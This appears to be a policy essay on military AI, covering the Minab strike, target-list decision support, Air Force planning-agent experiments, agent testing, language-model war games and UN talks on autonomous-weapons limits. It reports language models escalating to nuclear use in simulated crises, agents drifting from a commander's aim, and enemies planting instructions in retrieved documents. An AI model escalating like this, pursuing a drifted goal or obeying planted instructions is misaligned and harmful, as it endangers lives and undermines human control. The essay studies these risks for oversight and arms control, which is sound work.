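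Later reports support much of this. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, which found that an analyst had noticed the changes at the site in 2019. The analyst recorded them in a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. People reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database.

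There were also warnings closer to the strike. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays a CNN report in which three sources said the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, but people ignored the alerts for the sake of "expediency".

The evidence that AI contributed comes from Bloomberg, which found that Pentagon investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and an over-reliance on AI, as The Straits Times reported in October 2026. That conflicts with Albergotti's headline but not necessarily with his account of the database, because people can rely too much on software that processes a wrong entry as designed. None of these reports shows that Maven or Claude first proposed the school or misidentified it in an image.

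The full report of the inquiry could explain what the investigators meant. Officials told Bloomberg that it had been nearly complete for months, but that senior Pentagon officials intended to hold it back until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. An official quoted in a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent said that investigators needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers. Bills in both houses of Congress included provisions meant to force the report's release.

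More automation might have prevented the attack. Albergotti notes that an internet search would have found the school, and The Decoder describes proposals to check targets automatically against services such as Google Maps. Such a check would be easy to run on every entry in a list. But if CNN's sources are right, the platform had already produced a warning, and another would have helped only if somebody had been obliged to act on it. Schwartz, in *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school*, cites NPR's report that Central Command had only one person assigned to reducing civilian casualties when the war began.

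### Narrow attacks from a shared list

The attack on the school would have complied with almost any limit on duration and area. A person had approved the target, so the missile spent no time choosing one itself, and its geographic scope was a set of coordinates. The restrictions that would keep a Harpy away from a school would not have prevented this attack, because the missile probably went exactly where its users sent it.

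*The New York Times* reported that the imagery behind the attack was seven years old. Suppose that 1 per cent of the military sites on a target list pass into civilian use each year. After seven years without an update, about 6.8 per cent of the entries would be wrong. A list can therefore become outdated, as a user's knowledge of a minefield can, even if each weapon used against it is active for only minutes. A limit on the age of the supporting intelligence would address this problem, but a limit on how long the weapon may operate does not.

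The rate of attack determines how much harm a shared fault does before anyone notices it. Suppose one entry in 200 is wrong, and commanders need a week to discover the problem and stop using the list. In that time, they would make an average of 3.5 wrong attacks at 100 attacks a day and 35 at 1,000 a day, even with equally good data and the same attention from reviewers to each target.

Scharre's measure of damage potential, the harm a weapon can do between failing and being corrected, applies well to this problem. Correcting a target list takes longer than switching off a Patriot battery, which an officer can do in seconds, because people must find out what went wrong and recheck every entry with the same fault. CNN reported that it took a week before evidence began to emerge that outdated intelligence had contributed to the Minab strike.

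Hudson complains that the Pentagon has no rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. A pause would delay the attacker's strikes, and an enemy might use the time to move launchers out of danger. Commanders could limit the delay by suspending only the target list entries based on the same kind of intelligence as the strike that caused the harm. In Minab's case, they could have stopped attacking fixed sites whose imagery was old and continued to attack launchers that a drone was watching.

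### Whether quick approval is control

Blanchard and Bruun warn that speed and automation bias, which also affected Patriot crews, could make operators passive approvers, turning decision-support systems into "de facto" autonomous weapons. In their example, Habsora, people formally authorise each strike, but the system is reportedly designed for rapid cycles with as little friction as possible between a recommendation and an attack.

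The number of seconds an officer spends approving a target is an imperfect test of this, because others may already have studied the target for days. According to Albergotti, reviewers would have looked at the Minab target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, on top of earlier checks over many years. More time with the same database entry would probably not have saved the school, because reviewers had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared new satellite images with old ones.

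It matters more whether the person approving has evidence from a source other than the one behind the recommendation, and enough time to use it. A person at a C-RAM gun can quickly confirm that an incoming object is a rocket because there is little else to check. To confirm that a man is a militant, an officer would have to look at who he is and what he does, and knowing his sex doesn't help much. If +972's account is right, many approvals of Lavender's targets were not real decisions about whether the person was a lawful target.

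Armed forces could test how well a reviewer catches wrongly listed civilians by inserting the records of known civilians into the reviewer's queue during training and counting how many are rejected. Approval by a reviewer who rejects nine in ten of them is a useful safeguard, even if it is quick. If the reviewer rejects almost none, a longer waiting time or a second signature from someone who sees the same information would add little.

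Even if officers approve Lavender's targets without real review, it differs from an autonomous weapon in an important way, because the attacks stop if the officers stop approving names. A Patriot battery in automatic mode continues to fire if its crew do nothing. People who use decision support can therefore halt the attacks, which the user of a Harpy cannot do. But they may have lost much of their control over who is attacked, and critics are right that a formal power to refuse does not restore that control if the reviewer cannot tell which names to refuse.

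Connecting the software to a weapon can remove this difference. Blanchard and Bruun note that some experimental programs already link decision support to fire-control systems, so the AI can cue a weapon automatically. They argue that whether a system counts as decision support or an autonomous weapon may depend as much on its configuration and rules of engagement as on its design, as Patriot's two modes show.

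The classification affects both legal review and commercial contracts. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I clearly requires the states that have accepted it to review new autonomous weapons for legality, but it is less clear whether they must also review software that only recommends targets. The ICRC has argued that they must if the software influences how armed forces use their weapons. Anthropic's contract terms allowed Claude to operate in Maven but restricted its use in fully autonomous lethal weapons. CSIS reports that the company refused the Pentagon's demand in 2026 to remove such restrictions, and that the Pentagon then designated it a supply-chain risk.

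Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for much longer than decision support. Blanchard and Bruun see three options: add decision support to the existing talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process, or make no special arrangement. They recommend that states consider whether a separate process is needed. PAX and Privacy International want a moratorium on AI systems for the use of force, including decision support, until there are international rules and effective safeguards. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not cover Lavender or Maven as their users describe them, but it could cover either system if that system's recommendations began to trigger attacks without a person's approval.

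## Software agents that plan and direct operations

Lavender and Maven help officers choose what to attack. Commanders also have to decide the purpose and order of the attacks, which units will carry them out, and how to supply those units. The Pentagon now wants AI agents to help with these decisions. An agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that receives a goal, then chooses its own steps and uses other software to reach it.

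Officers already delegate in a similar way. Under "mission command", which NATO and many Western armies profess to follow, a commander states the purpose, method and desired end of an operation, and subordinates work out the rest. A lieutenant who has to keep a road open until noon can decide where to put the checkpoints. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that people will move from controlling machines to commanding them in this sense as the machines become more autonomous. A machine commanded this way has a very broad task, because it has to work out what the task consists of.

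### What exists in 2026

In 2016 Horowitz knew of no planning system of this kind, even in research, but that has changed. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 includes a project called Agent Network, which is to develop agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning through execution", according to a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026).

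The Department of War launched Agent Network in June. Its announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The department promises rigorous testing and states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". By that description, it is a decision-support system. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026) noted continuing concerns about how much power such agents have and who governs them.

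Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in May that Maven had more than 50,000 users and that his office was developing an "agentic" project with US European Command to improve decision-making and automate processes (Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*). The Pentagon's general AI platform had deployed over 60,000 agents, but this is weak evidence of how widely agents direct units, because Stanley's examples were office tasks (searching the US legal code and giving guidance on the law of war).

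No armed force appears to have announced software that plans an operation and orders units to carry it out without a person's approval. Horowitz's third level therefore exists only in parts, as several programs that can each do some of a planning staff's work. The US Air Force has begun to join these programs together.

### The Air Force's planning experiments

The Air Force tests planning software in two-week experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Software companies and a military team build tools beside the officers who would use them. The first experiment took place in Las Vegas in April 2025, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. In the second, the tools matched weapons to targets. In the third, they produced "courses of action", such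 as a bomber's route and the refuelling, jamming and other support it would need. A later event, MASH, combined tools from the first three DASH experiments.

| Experiment | Speed with software | Speed of people alone | Usable plans, software | Usable plans, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, summer 2025 | About 8 seconds | About 16 minutes | 70% for one tool | Accuracy "on par" with the software |
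| DASH 3, September 2025 | Under a minute | About 19 minutes | 97% for the best tool | 48% |
| MASH, May 2026 | Five or six tasks in about an hour, by one officer's account | One task in 50 to 60 minutes | Not published | Not published |
| DASH, July 2026 | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published |

In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). That is about 300 solutions per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each would need almost 17 hours to check 6,000 solutions. If only 70 per cent were valid, the rate for one tool, 1,800 of them would be unusable. According to the article, one adjustment to that tool would have raised its rate above 90 per cent.

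Robert Claude, a US Space Force general involved in the experiment, was more cautious. He said that the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" and gave the example of software that chose a weapon with an infrared sensor for a cloudy day (The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*). Such an error is easy to correct once noticed, but even an officer who knows that infrared sensors work poorly through cloud may not think to check whether the software accounted for this.

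The result of DASH 3 looks much stronger. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, Henley reports that the best tool produced usable plans twice as often as the officers did. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, explained several limits to the comparison in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave officers problems outside their training, an hour to solve them and about 20 pages of unfamiliar material to read beforehand. Some officers forgot parts of this material under pressure, whereas the company behind the 97 per cent tool had converted all of it into a form its software could read easily.

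DASH 3 is therefore good evidence that software can use a large amount of new written information faster and more completely than officers under stress. It does not show that software would beat an experienced staff at its usual work, or do as well with the incomplete and deceptive reports of a real war. Organisers also had to add the effects of weather by hand, the kind of detail that had caused errors in DASH 2.

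Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that producing courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of planning. If software got each step right 97 per cent of the time and nobody corrected its errors, 67 per cent of plans (0.97¹³) would contain no mistakes. For people who got each step right 48 per cent of the time, the figure would be about seven plans in 100,000. Armed forces clearly do better, partly because planners notice mistakes at one step and repair them at the next. A planning system's ability to catch its own errors may therefore matter as much as its accuracy at any single step.

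In the MASH exercise, an "orchestrator", a program that passes data between other programs, linked tools that work out what can be done to a target, choose the means and add the necessary support. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) reports that the number and quality of plans rose markedly in the second week, but does not say what share were usable. According to Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, the organisers also changed the rules of engagement during the exercise in July 2026. Such a change is a demanding test of whether software will drop a plan that has become unlawful, but the Air Force has not published how often the tools did so.

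### Four assumptions behind ordinary tests

In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) ask how much confidence tests can give in such planning software. They collected 240 testing practices, mainly from American, British and NATO documents, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They found that ordinary tests rely on eight assumptions, which they group under specifiability, stability, composability and supervisability. Agents weaken all eight, so a planner can pass every required test without giving its users good reason to expect the same behaviour in the field.

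In one scenario, a planning agent receives a campaign objective from a commander. It gives parts of the problem to three other agents, which handle supply, strikes and intelligence collection, and combines their answers into courses of action. It remembers earlier sessions and revises its options without being asked when the enemy moves or the weather changes.

Specifiability means that testers can describe in advance what the system may do, what information it will receive and what it will be connected to. They can then divide the possibilities into classes and test a sample from each. This is easy for a mine, because its only input is weight. For an agent, Richard and colleagues give the example of two proposals to reassign a unit. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The other, an hour before the main attack, takes away the unit screening it. A tester who put both into a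 class called "unit reassignment" might test only the harmless one.

The planner also chooses which sources to consult, so testers cannot fix all its inputs beforehand. If it never queries the database that lists hospitals, an officer who does not know about the omission may think the plan is complete. An enemy may plant instructions in a document that the planner retrieves, and a language model can mistake them for orders. When an ally's system joins the network after testing, the planner gains new information and perhaps new ways to act, and the ally brings its own rules on the use of force.

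Stability means that the planner in use is the same, in all important respects, as the planner that was tested. Two headquarters that give a planner the same problem may receive different plans, because a small difference in an early step affects every later one. Neither plan is necessarily wrong, but testing one gives limited information about the other. A planner can also begin to behave differently because of what it has stored in memory. Developers know when they have retrained a drone's recognition software, but a change caused by memory involves no new version that would prompt another test.

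A planning agent's aim may also shift. Suppose a commander wants to keep a port usable, and the agent proposes moving air defences from the port to a railway that supplies it. The agent may have found evidence of an attack on the railway, or it may have started to treat the movement of supplies as the aim, regardless of the port. The proposal would be the same in both cases. Richard and colleagues consider it an open problem to tell a sensible change of priorities from a misreading of what the commander wanted.

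Composability means that parts that work separately also work together. Suppose the strike agent plans to destroy a bridge at dawn, and the supply agent plans to send fuel trucks over it at noon. Each plan is sound by itself, and the conflict appears only when the planner combines them. Human staffs would probably notice it when they talked to each other, but the planner has replaced those conversations. Testing the whole system helps only if the results are consistent enough to interpret. Richard and colleagues cite research on ten recent methods of coordinating agents, in which seven had effects smaller than the normal variation between runs.

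Students at the US Naval Postgraduate School had described a related failure in *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021). They warned that an air-defence aid might choose the wrong action when another aid disagreed with it, and so let an attack through.

A system is supervisable if a person understands what it is doing and has the authority and time to stop it. Planning software produces the most proposals when events move fastest, which is when officers have the least time to review each one. Richard and colleagues point out that approval rates rise both when the software improves and when officers stop checking, so a high rate is ambiguous. They recommend recording which proposals officers reject and why.

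Human review of a campaign plan is harder to do and to test than review of a target list. An army can test reviewers of a target list by adding the records of known civilians, but experts often don't agree on what would be a wrong decision in a campaign plan, so it is harder to plant one. The reviewer must also check how the decisions fit together. An officer may have good reasons to approve a strike on a bridge and, an hour later, a route for fuel trucks, yet miss that the route crosses the bridge.

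### Comparison with a human staff

These arguments have limits, some of which Richard and colleagues acknowledge. They infer most of the problems from how agents work, not from experiments with military planners, and secret programmes may have solved some of these problems.

Human staffs also break the assumptions behind ordinary tests. Two staffs will rarely write the same plan, officers remember earlier campaigns, and subordinates misread their commander's intent. The failure of these tests therefore does not prove that a planning agent is worse than a staff, only that the tests cannot show it is good enough. Armies trust a staff because of years of training and shared experience, and because an officer who plans badly may lose the job, rather than because they have tested a sample of its plans. A new planning agent lacks these other grounds for trust. An error in a widely used agent may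 also appear in every headquarters at once, whereas a poor staff affects mainly its own.

Richard and colleagues think that testers can still support narrower claims. Testers can define one role for the agent, such as advising on supply, and test it only for that. They can examine the whole sequence of steps, since the agent may take a dangerous step on the way to a good final plan. Developers can also add a separate program that checks each action against fixed rules before it takes effect. It could block any order sent to a weapon without an officer's approval, but it could not enforce a rule like "follow the commander's intent", because nobody can write that rule precisely enough for a program to check.

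Checking every step by hand is slow, so developers often use a second language model to judge an agent's work. Richard and colleagues cite a study in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, increased the judge's false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. They conclude that such judges are better at finding cases for people to examine than at certifying a system.

### Longer tasks and reliability

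An agent can fail through many small mistakes, none of which would be serious alone. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, has tested how success changes with the length of a task, defined as the time a skilled person would need. The software may take far less time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimated in May 2026 that the task length at which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeds half the time is at least 16 hours. The length at which it succeeds 80 per cent of the time is much shorter, at 3 hours 6 minutes.

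Suppose the chance of a fatal mistake were the same in every hour of work. If the model succeeds half the time at 16 hours, its chance of success on a task of t hours would be

0.5^(t/16).

If the failure rate were constant over time, a model that completes half of 16-hour tasks would complete 80 per cent of tasks lasting 16 × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 5.2 hours. The measured figure is 3.1 hours, so the model fails more of the short tasks than a constant rate would predict. One likely reason is that tasks differ in kind as well as length. A model that cannot do a certain kind of task will fail even when the task is short.

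But the estimate of 16 hours is very uncertain, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. If the failure rate were constant, the ends of that interval would put the 80 per cent point at 2.7 and 17.7 hours. The measured 3.1 hours lies between them, so these figures do not rule out a constant rate. They show that reliability falls as tasks get longer, but do not establish the exact pattern of the decline.

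The uncertainty is much greater for a task the size of a military plan, which might take six officers eight hours each, or 48 hours of work in total. If the failure rate is constant, the model would succeed at a task of that length one time in eight on the central estimate, and between 2 and 55 per cent of the time across the interval. These figures extrapolate well beyond what METR can measure reliably.

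METR's tasks also mostly involve software rather than war. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, and no enemy is trying to mislead the model. A planner may get no such feedback until the operation has begun. But a flawed plan can still be useful. An officer in DASH 3 described some of the software's answers as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good foundation. The decline in success on longer tasks is therefore a stronger argument against letting a planner issue orders than against letting it write a first draft.

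The planner may do 48 hours' worth of work in a few minutes, in which case limiting its running time would barely reduce the number of judgements it makes. Giving it a smaller part of the plan would reduce that number, and would also let an officer check the result before the next step depends on it.

### War games played by language models

DASH tested how to carry out an attack, while researchers have used war games to examine the broader judgement of whether to attack at all. In an early example, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024), five language models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, played countries' military and political leaders, and another model worked out the consequences of their actions.

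*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises the results. All five models showed statistically significant escalation at the start. Peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, but most of the models occasionally chose violence or even nuclear weapons. Those models are long out of date, but a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer ones, including o1 and Claude 3.5.

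Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) used later models in simulated nuclear crises. At least one side made nuclear threats or signals in every game, and both did in 95 per cent. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons or went further in 86 per cent of its games and made strategic nuclear threats in 64 per cent, but it never started an all-out nuclear war. Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn of a game. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because of simulated accidents. No model made even a symbolic concession when it was losing.

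The sample may be small, since the two percentages for Claude match 12 and 9 games out of 14. With 14 games, the 95 per cent confidence interval around the 86 per cent would run from about 57 to 98 per cent. That would be enough to show that Claude often crossed the nuclear threshold in this game, but not to estimate the rate precisely.

The rules of a game can also produce escalation. In *Age of LLM*, Ricci (2026) had 15 models play 54 matches on a small grid, with each player trying to destroy the other's base. A rush to nuclear weapons dominated in 85 per cent of all matches, and in 78 per cent of those played under the later, more consistent rules. The game lets both players launch secretly and at the same time, so a player who waits may never get to launch. Ricci attributes the rush largely to this rule, not to a failure to understand deterrence.

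Language models can also answer the same prompt differently each time. Richard and colleagues cite research in which repeated runs varied substantially, even with settings that users expected to give identical results. Researchers therefore need many games to estimate an escalation rate well, and the rate depends on the model and the rules of the game. They also need to compare it with the rate for human players under the same rules, because people may take risks in a game that they would not take in a war.

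For these reasons, an escalation rate of 86 per cent in a game does not predict how often planning software would escalate in military use. It is more worrying that extreme choices recur across several generations of models and quite different games. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* argues that there is currently no way to verify that an advanced model will not make a catastrophic decision in military use. Richard and colleagues' work supports this for open-ended tasks. A force that leaves such decisions to people does not need this verification, provided that the software does not present an escalation as a routine option.

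### How two sides' software could interact

Neither side in a war can test its planner against the one the other side will use, however carefully it tests its own. Horowitz warned that the algorithms of several countries could interact to produce a military version of the 2010 "flash crash", in which US share prices plunged and largely recovered in well under an hour. He attributed the crash to high-frequency trading algorithms, which buy and sell in fractions of a second. In such a crash, falling prices cause some programs to sell, which pushes prices down further and causes other programs to sell. This can happen even if every program follows its rules correctly.

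A military version is conjecture, with no documented case. One country's planner might detect that the other country has moved missile launchers and propose putting more aircraft on alert. The other country's planner might treat the alert as preparation for an attack and propose dispersing more launchers. The first planner would then have stronger evidence of a threat than before, though neither government had decided to attack.

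Neither side could easily foresee this, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose country A's planner responds to each unit of the other side's military activity with 1.3 units of its own, and country B's planner responds with 0.9. B's planner looks safe when tested alone because it always responds with less activity than it faces. But each full round multiplies the activity by 1.3 × 0.9 = 1.17, so after ten rounds it is almost five times as great. If A's planner responded with 1.1 units instead, the multiplier would be 0.99 and the exchange would slowly die down. B would have to know how strongly A's planner responds to tell which would happen.

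The speed of an exchange determines whether people can step in. If activity grows fivefold over ten rounds, diplomats have ten days to intervene before then if each round takes a day, but only ten minutes if each takes a minute. Aircraft and ships slow the exchange because they take hours or days to prepare and move, and requiring human approval also slows it. The danger is greater where software can act in seconds, as in air defence or cyber operations.

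Human approval may also fail to stop escalation, because an officer who sees one proposal at a time would find each response only a little stronger than the move that prompted it. To notice the pattern, someone would have to follow the whole exchange and consider that the enemy's last move may have been a reaction to their own side's.

Two enemies have no common authority that could stop both of their planners at once, the way a stock exchange can suspend trading for everyone. Each government can switch off its own planner, but doing so during a crisis is risky because the other side may really be preparing to attack.

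## Rules that cap time, area and number of attacks

Governments can agree before a war on limits to how weapons are used. In a 2020 report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross, Boulanin and colleagues sorted the possible controls into three groups. A user can restrict the weapon itself, for example by putting a timer on a mine. A user can also control the surroundings, for example by fencing a minefield. Finally, a person can supervise the weapon and intervene, as a Patriot crew can with its override.

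Caps on time, area and number of attacks restrict the weapon itself. They appear in some form in an American military directive, in proposals by the Red Cross, and in a text that government experts negotiated in Geneva. None gives a figure in hours or square kilometres, so it matters who sets the limits and what the weapon must do when it reaches them.

### The American directive

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, governs autonomy in American weapons. The 2023 version requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing.

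This clause requires the weapon to stay within a limit that its user has chosen, but does not specify how tight the limit should be. A commander could have a munition search 1,000 square kilometres for a whole day and still satisfy the clause, as long as the munition reliably stopped at the end of the day. Senior officials must also approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, and they could refuse a design meant for such long searches.

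The clause is most useful when communications fail. If a weapon's communications are jammed, its time limit cannot be extended, so it has to stop when the limit expires. But if the commander allowed two weeks at the outset, the weapon could go on attacking for two weeks.

### The Red Cross position

The ICRC has called for binding rules since 2021, and restated its reasons in an October 2025 paper that it reissued in March 2026. The paper starts from existing law, which requires a commander to judge whether an attack is lawful. The user of an autonomous weapon does not know which object it will strike, so the commander has to judge every strike it might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, and allow for foreseeable changes. A Harpy's user may be able to do that if the enemy has six fixed radar sites, but nobody can do it for a munition that may attack any truck in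 a province.

The ICRC would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon: those whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposes limits on target types, duration, area and scale, and would allow their use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. A person would have to supervise the weapon and be able to deactivate it in time, or the weapon would have to destroy or neutralise itself where necessary.

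ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) states that it is difficult to envisage realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon that targets people would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on wounded or surrendering soldiers. The risk to soldiers matters even if, as a supporter of such weapons could argue, one guarding an empty stretch of front line endangers no civilians. For example, the cameras on small drones in Ukraine may not show from a kilometre away whether a person's hands are raised. Better cameras would help with that, but they might still not distinguish a badly wounded soldier from one lying in wait.

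The same paper proposes restricting the remaining weapons to military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus becomes a military objective while it carries troops and may lose that status before the weapon strikes, whereas a warship's status rarely changes that quickly. Of all the proposed limits, this one and the ban on targeting people restrict task breadth the most, because the machine no longer has to make whole kinds of judgement.

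### The Geneva draft

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) is a draft dated 18 December 2025 by experts meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It would prohibit the use of an autonomous weapon if the weapon's effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. This is narrower than the first of the ICRC's bans because it rules out only a particular use of a weapon. An army could keep the weapon and argue that the next use is different.

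The draft also lists measures that states "should" take to ensure human judgement and control. These include limiting the duration, geographical scope, number of engagements and types of target, keeping the weapon within a defined perimeter, and using it only against "military objects". States should also ensure that the weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters, such as its area or targets, without human intervention.

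| Matter | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | ICRC | GGE draft (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can change | A proposal for a binding treaty | A draft without agreed legal force |
| Bans | No type of weapon; senior review of most new ones | Unpredictable weapons and those that target people | Uses whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit |
| Types of target | Left mainly to the user and the review | Military objectives by nature | "Military objects" |
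| Time and area | Whatever the commander and operator intend | Limits on both, and no civilians present | Limits on both, within a defined perimeter |
| Number of attacks | No separate cap | Part of a limit on "scale" | A limit on engagements |
| Stopping | End the attack or ask an operator | Supervision and deactivation, or self-destruction where necessary | Timely deactivation, self-destruction or neutralisation |

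### Whether the clause survived

On 1 September 2026, at the start of the experts' last week, the draft still included the limits. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement by Bonnie Docherty, praises a paragraph that listed limits on scale, type of target, time, space and number of engagements.

The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, then proposed new wording that kept target types, duration and area but dropped the number of engagements. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of one of that week's sessions, Norway, Nigeria and the Red Cross asked for the number to be restored. Norway accepted that "scale" already covered it, but argued that requiring a new authorisation after a certain number of attacks is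 a very practical way to keep a weapon in line with its commander's intent.

On 3 September the chair circulated another version. He explains in a second transcript with the same title, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), that part of the list of measures essentially followed the experts' 2023 report. That report advised states to limit, when necessary, the types of target and the duration, geographical scope and scale of operations.

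The group adopted its final text by consensus on the night of 4 September. The text was not yet public two days later, according to the AFP report in Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) says that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text, and that the final version no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. It does not list limits on time and area among the elements lost.

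Delegates described other gaps at a preparatory meeting the following week. According to the transcript, United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria regretted that important paragraphs were gone and that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama regretted the loss of some of the practical guidance on human judgement and control. France listed limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters among the missing elements.

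Limits on time and area therefore probably survived in some form, but these accounts do not show the exact wording or whether the cap on engagements returned. The limits were also unlikely to be obligations. In a session a few hours before adoption, which the United Nations also transcribed, Turkey listed paragraphs that used "must". The paragraph containing the control measures was not on the list, although Turkey did not say the list was complete.

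Governments had disagreed all week about how binding the measures should be. Israel wanted to present them as examples of practical tools, and Canada did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations. The Red Cross delegate said all of them were required for every autonomous weapon and only the details would vary. If Israel's reading prevails, a state could set no limit on duration and still claim to have followed the text.

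The definition could also exempt some weapons from the limits. In den Bosch recorded the group's understanding that a weapon meets the definition if it chooses among a class of targets, such as any tank. He distinguished this from choosing within a specific group that people have identified, such as a particular formation. The distinction is sensible when a munition picks one of five tanks that its user is watching, but it would be less so if the formation then drove into a town and the munition followed.

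### The Review Conference of November 2026

The text went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which ended on 21 November. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, unsuccessfully proposed negotiations on a binding agreement. The conference instead agreed to continue work for another two years, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

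A group of experts is to develop an instrument in that time and recommend whether it should be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the path to a binding instrument was "still open", according to A News. For now, the agreement creates no new restrictions.

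Most states supported a treaty. By September, 76 states wanted to move to negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. In October, 163 states supported a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly. But the convention works by consensus, so a small minority has great influence. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Head Topics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons*.

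At the September preparatory meeting, Austria argued that the technology was advancing too fast for more deliberation, that separate national interpretations could undermine international law, and that another round of discussion would not resolve the issues left open by the last one. South Africa thought it would be hard to justify going back to mere discussion after more than a decade. Panama doubted that repeating the talks was worth the cost, and suggested at most five days of meetings if the mandate did not change.

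Russia told the same meeting that existing law applies in full, that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. It wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control. The United States stressed that experts still had to clarify how existing law applies and when a state should review a modified weapon. It wanted several more years for this work, along with voluntary exchanges about national practice. India warned against stigmatising new technology and pointed out that states face different security conditions.

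Some governments took positions between these groups. China has supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*. China also wants agreement on definitions and scope first, so its support does not commit it to any date.

Russia is right that the law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon. That law covered landmines too, yet governments still found it useful to set specific limits of 30 and 120 days. A laboratory can test whether a mine destroys itself within 30 days, but not whether a commander has limited an attack "adequately". The American argument about time is stronger for weapons that are changing quickly, but limits on duration and area depend little on the technology inside the weapon. A treaty could set those limits first and leave the review of learning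 software for later.

During the experts' last week, Singapore said that an air-defence system facing threats only seconds away could not comply with a rule requiring people to be able to apply their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. Norway answered that a person need not control the system constantly, but must be able to act on a judgement whenever the law requires one. Caps fit that answer well because an officer can limit a battery's automatic mode to the ten minutes of an expected missile attack without approving each interception.

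### A cap on a loitering munition

A simple example shows how limits on time and area work together. An army sends a loitering munition to look for tanks, in a region with one civilian bulldozer for every ten square kilometres. Two more bulldozers arrive each hour in every 50 square kilometres, and none leave. The software mistakes one bulldozer in 100 for a tank. If there are no tanks and the munition inspects every bulldozer until it attacks or its time runs out, the chance of a wrong attack is roughly:

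| Area searched | One hour | Five hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50 square kilometres | 7% | 14% |
| 1,000 square kilometres | 75% | 95% |

Reducing the area helps more here because many bulldozers are present at the start. On a quiet road that fills with traffic in the morning, reducing the time would help more.

Both limits depend on knowing roughly how many false targets there are. If there were ten times as many bulldozers as the user thought, and ten times as many arriving, the chance of a wrong attack in the smallest and shortest search would be about 50 per cent instead of 7. A limit on the number of attacks does not depend on such an estimate. A munition that destroys itself when it attacks can make only one wrong attack, however many bulldozers it encounters. But a hundred munitions can make a hundred wrong attacks, so the limit has to cover all the munitions launched together.

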